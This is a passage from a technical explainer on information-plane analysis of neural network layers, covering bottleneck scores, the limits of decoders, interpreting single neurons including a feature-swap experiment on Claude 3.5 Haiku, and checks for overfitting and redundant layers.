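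The ratio of input dimensions to filters predicted a layer's score better than depth did. To calculate it, the researchers counted how many principal components hold 98% of the variance in the layer's input patches, and divided this by the number of filters. Layers with a ratio below 1 had scores near 1 at any depth, and higher ratios went with lower scores in every network. Four ResNet50 layers of identical shape had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and scores of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38 respectively.

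The researchers also replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones. Across 13 models, four of them trained on smaller datasets, the average difference in score between trained and random weights was small, from −0.10 to +0.04. Trained weights gave lower scores in ten of the 13 models. Much of the information loss therefore comes from the layer's shape and the variety of its input rather than from training.

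To find out which aspects of training matter, they copied one property at a time from the trained weights to the random ones. Copying the directions the filters respond to raised the score in 11 of 13 models. Matching how often each neuron is active lowered it in all 13. These effects can cancel, so a difference near zero does not mean training left the layer's behaviour unchanged.

A layer can have a low score even when no information is missing. The scrambled layer above has both bits, but a linear decoder recovers only b and learns nothing about a, so R² is 0.5. A stronger decoder would score 1. In the image classifiers, wider decoders kept improving the scores of layers with a real bottleneck, so the researchers treat their values as lower bounds. The method also uses the output at only one position at a time. With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel per step, most input values enter nine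 overlapping patches, so neighbouring outputs may preserve information that a single output loses.

A high score is also inconclusive, because R² gives most weight to whatever varies most. If a patch consists of two independent numbers with variances of 99 and 1, a decoder that recovers only the first still scores 0.99. The researchers compared the score with exact mutual information in simplified versions of four ResNet18 layers, with Gaussian inputs and added noise. In 6 of 16 comparisons between trained and random filters, the filters with more mutual information had the lower score.

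### Can single neurons be interpreted?

The 50 networks trained by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby support the claim that a neuron's index has no fixed meaning across training runs, but not their broader remark that interpreting single neurons can be meaningless. Suppose neuron 1 stores the label in one run and neuron 2 stores it in another. Neuron 1 has no role common to both runs, but one can still identify which neuron stores the label in each network, and test this by setting that neuron to the opposite value and checking whether the output changes.

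The remark matters more when a feature is spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron outputs a + b and another outputs a − b. Each alone gives only half a bit about a, because its output is 0 half the time and then reveals nothing about a. Their sum is 2a, which gives the full bit. Interpreting either neuron separately would be misleading, but the sum has a clear meaning. The point on the information plane is again (2,1), so the plane cannot show whether single neurons or combinations of them are the right units to study.

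In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such units in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used features learned from the model's activations in place of its neurons. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that features related to Texas were active before it answered Austin. When they replaced these with features related to California, the model answered Sacramento. This intervention is evidence that the model used the features for this answer, which neither a probe nor a pair of coordinates could provide. The result also supports part of the 2017 remark, because the features were not single neurons, but it does not support the idea that the inside of a network cannot be interpreted.

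### What a plot can suggest

The information plane can still show things worth checking, the best known being overfitting, which can appear as a late fall in the estimate of I(T;Y) on held-out data. I(X;T) rose during this fall in one study of very wide networks that Geiger reviews, but it fell in the 2017 networks with little training data, so the direction of I(X;T) is not a reliable sign of overfitting.

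Shrinking activations can also lower the estimate of I(T;Y), so the first check is to compare training and held-out loss over the same epochs. If the network is overfitting, probes can help locate the problem. One saves the layer when the estimate peaks and again at the end of training, trains a new probe on each version using part of the held-out data, and tests both probes on the rest. Equal results suggest that the layer has kept its usable label information and that the problem is in later layers.

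A plot can also suggest that a layer is redundant. In one of Nothnagel and Geiger's binary networks, the last hidden layer's I(X;T) rose towards that of the layer before it. If the two become equal, the last layer only maps each incoming pattern to its own new pattern, and they consider such a layer obsolete. They add that confirming this suspicion would require looking at the activations, which means listing the patterns and checking that no two merge.

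Even then, the layer may be useful. The three-neuron layer that made the scrambled label readable also mapped each incoming pattern to a distinct new one. A better check is to train a new output layer directly on the earlier hidden layer. If it matches the full network's accuracy on held-out data, the last hidden layer is unnecessary.

The third possibility is clustering by class. Comparing distances within and between classes can confirm it for real-valued activations, and counting the patterns that each class occupies can confirm it for binary ones. Tight clusters may still contain differences that a later layer can amplify, so it also helps to train a probe to predict something that varies within a class, such as the slant of a handwritten 7. If the probe works on new images, the layer has kept information about its input beyond the class.
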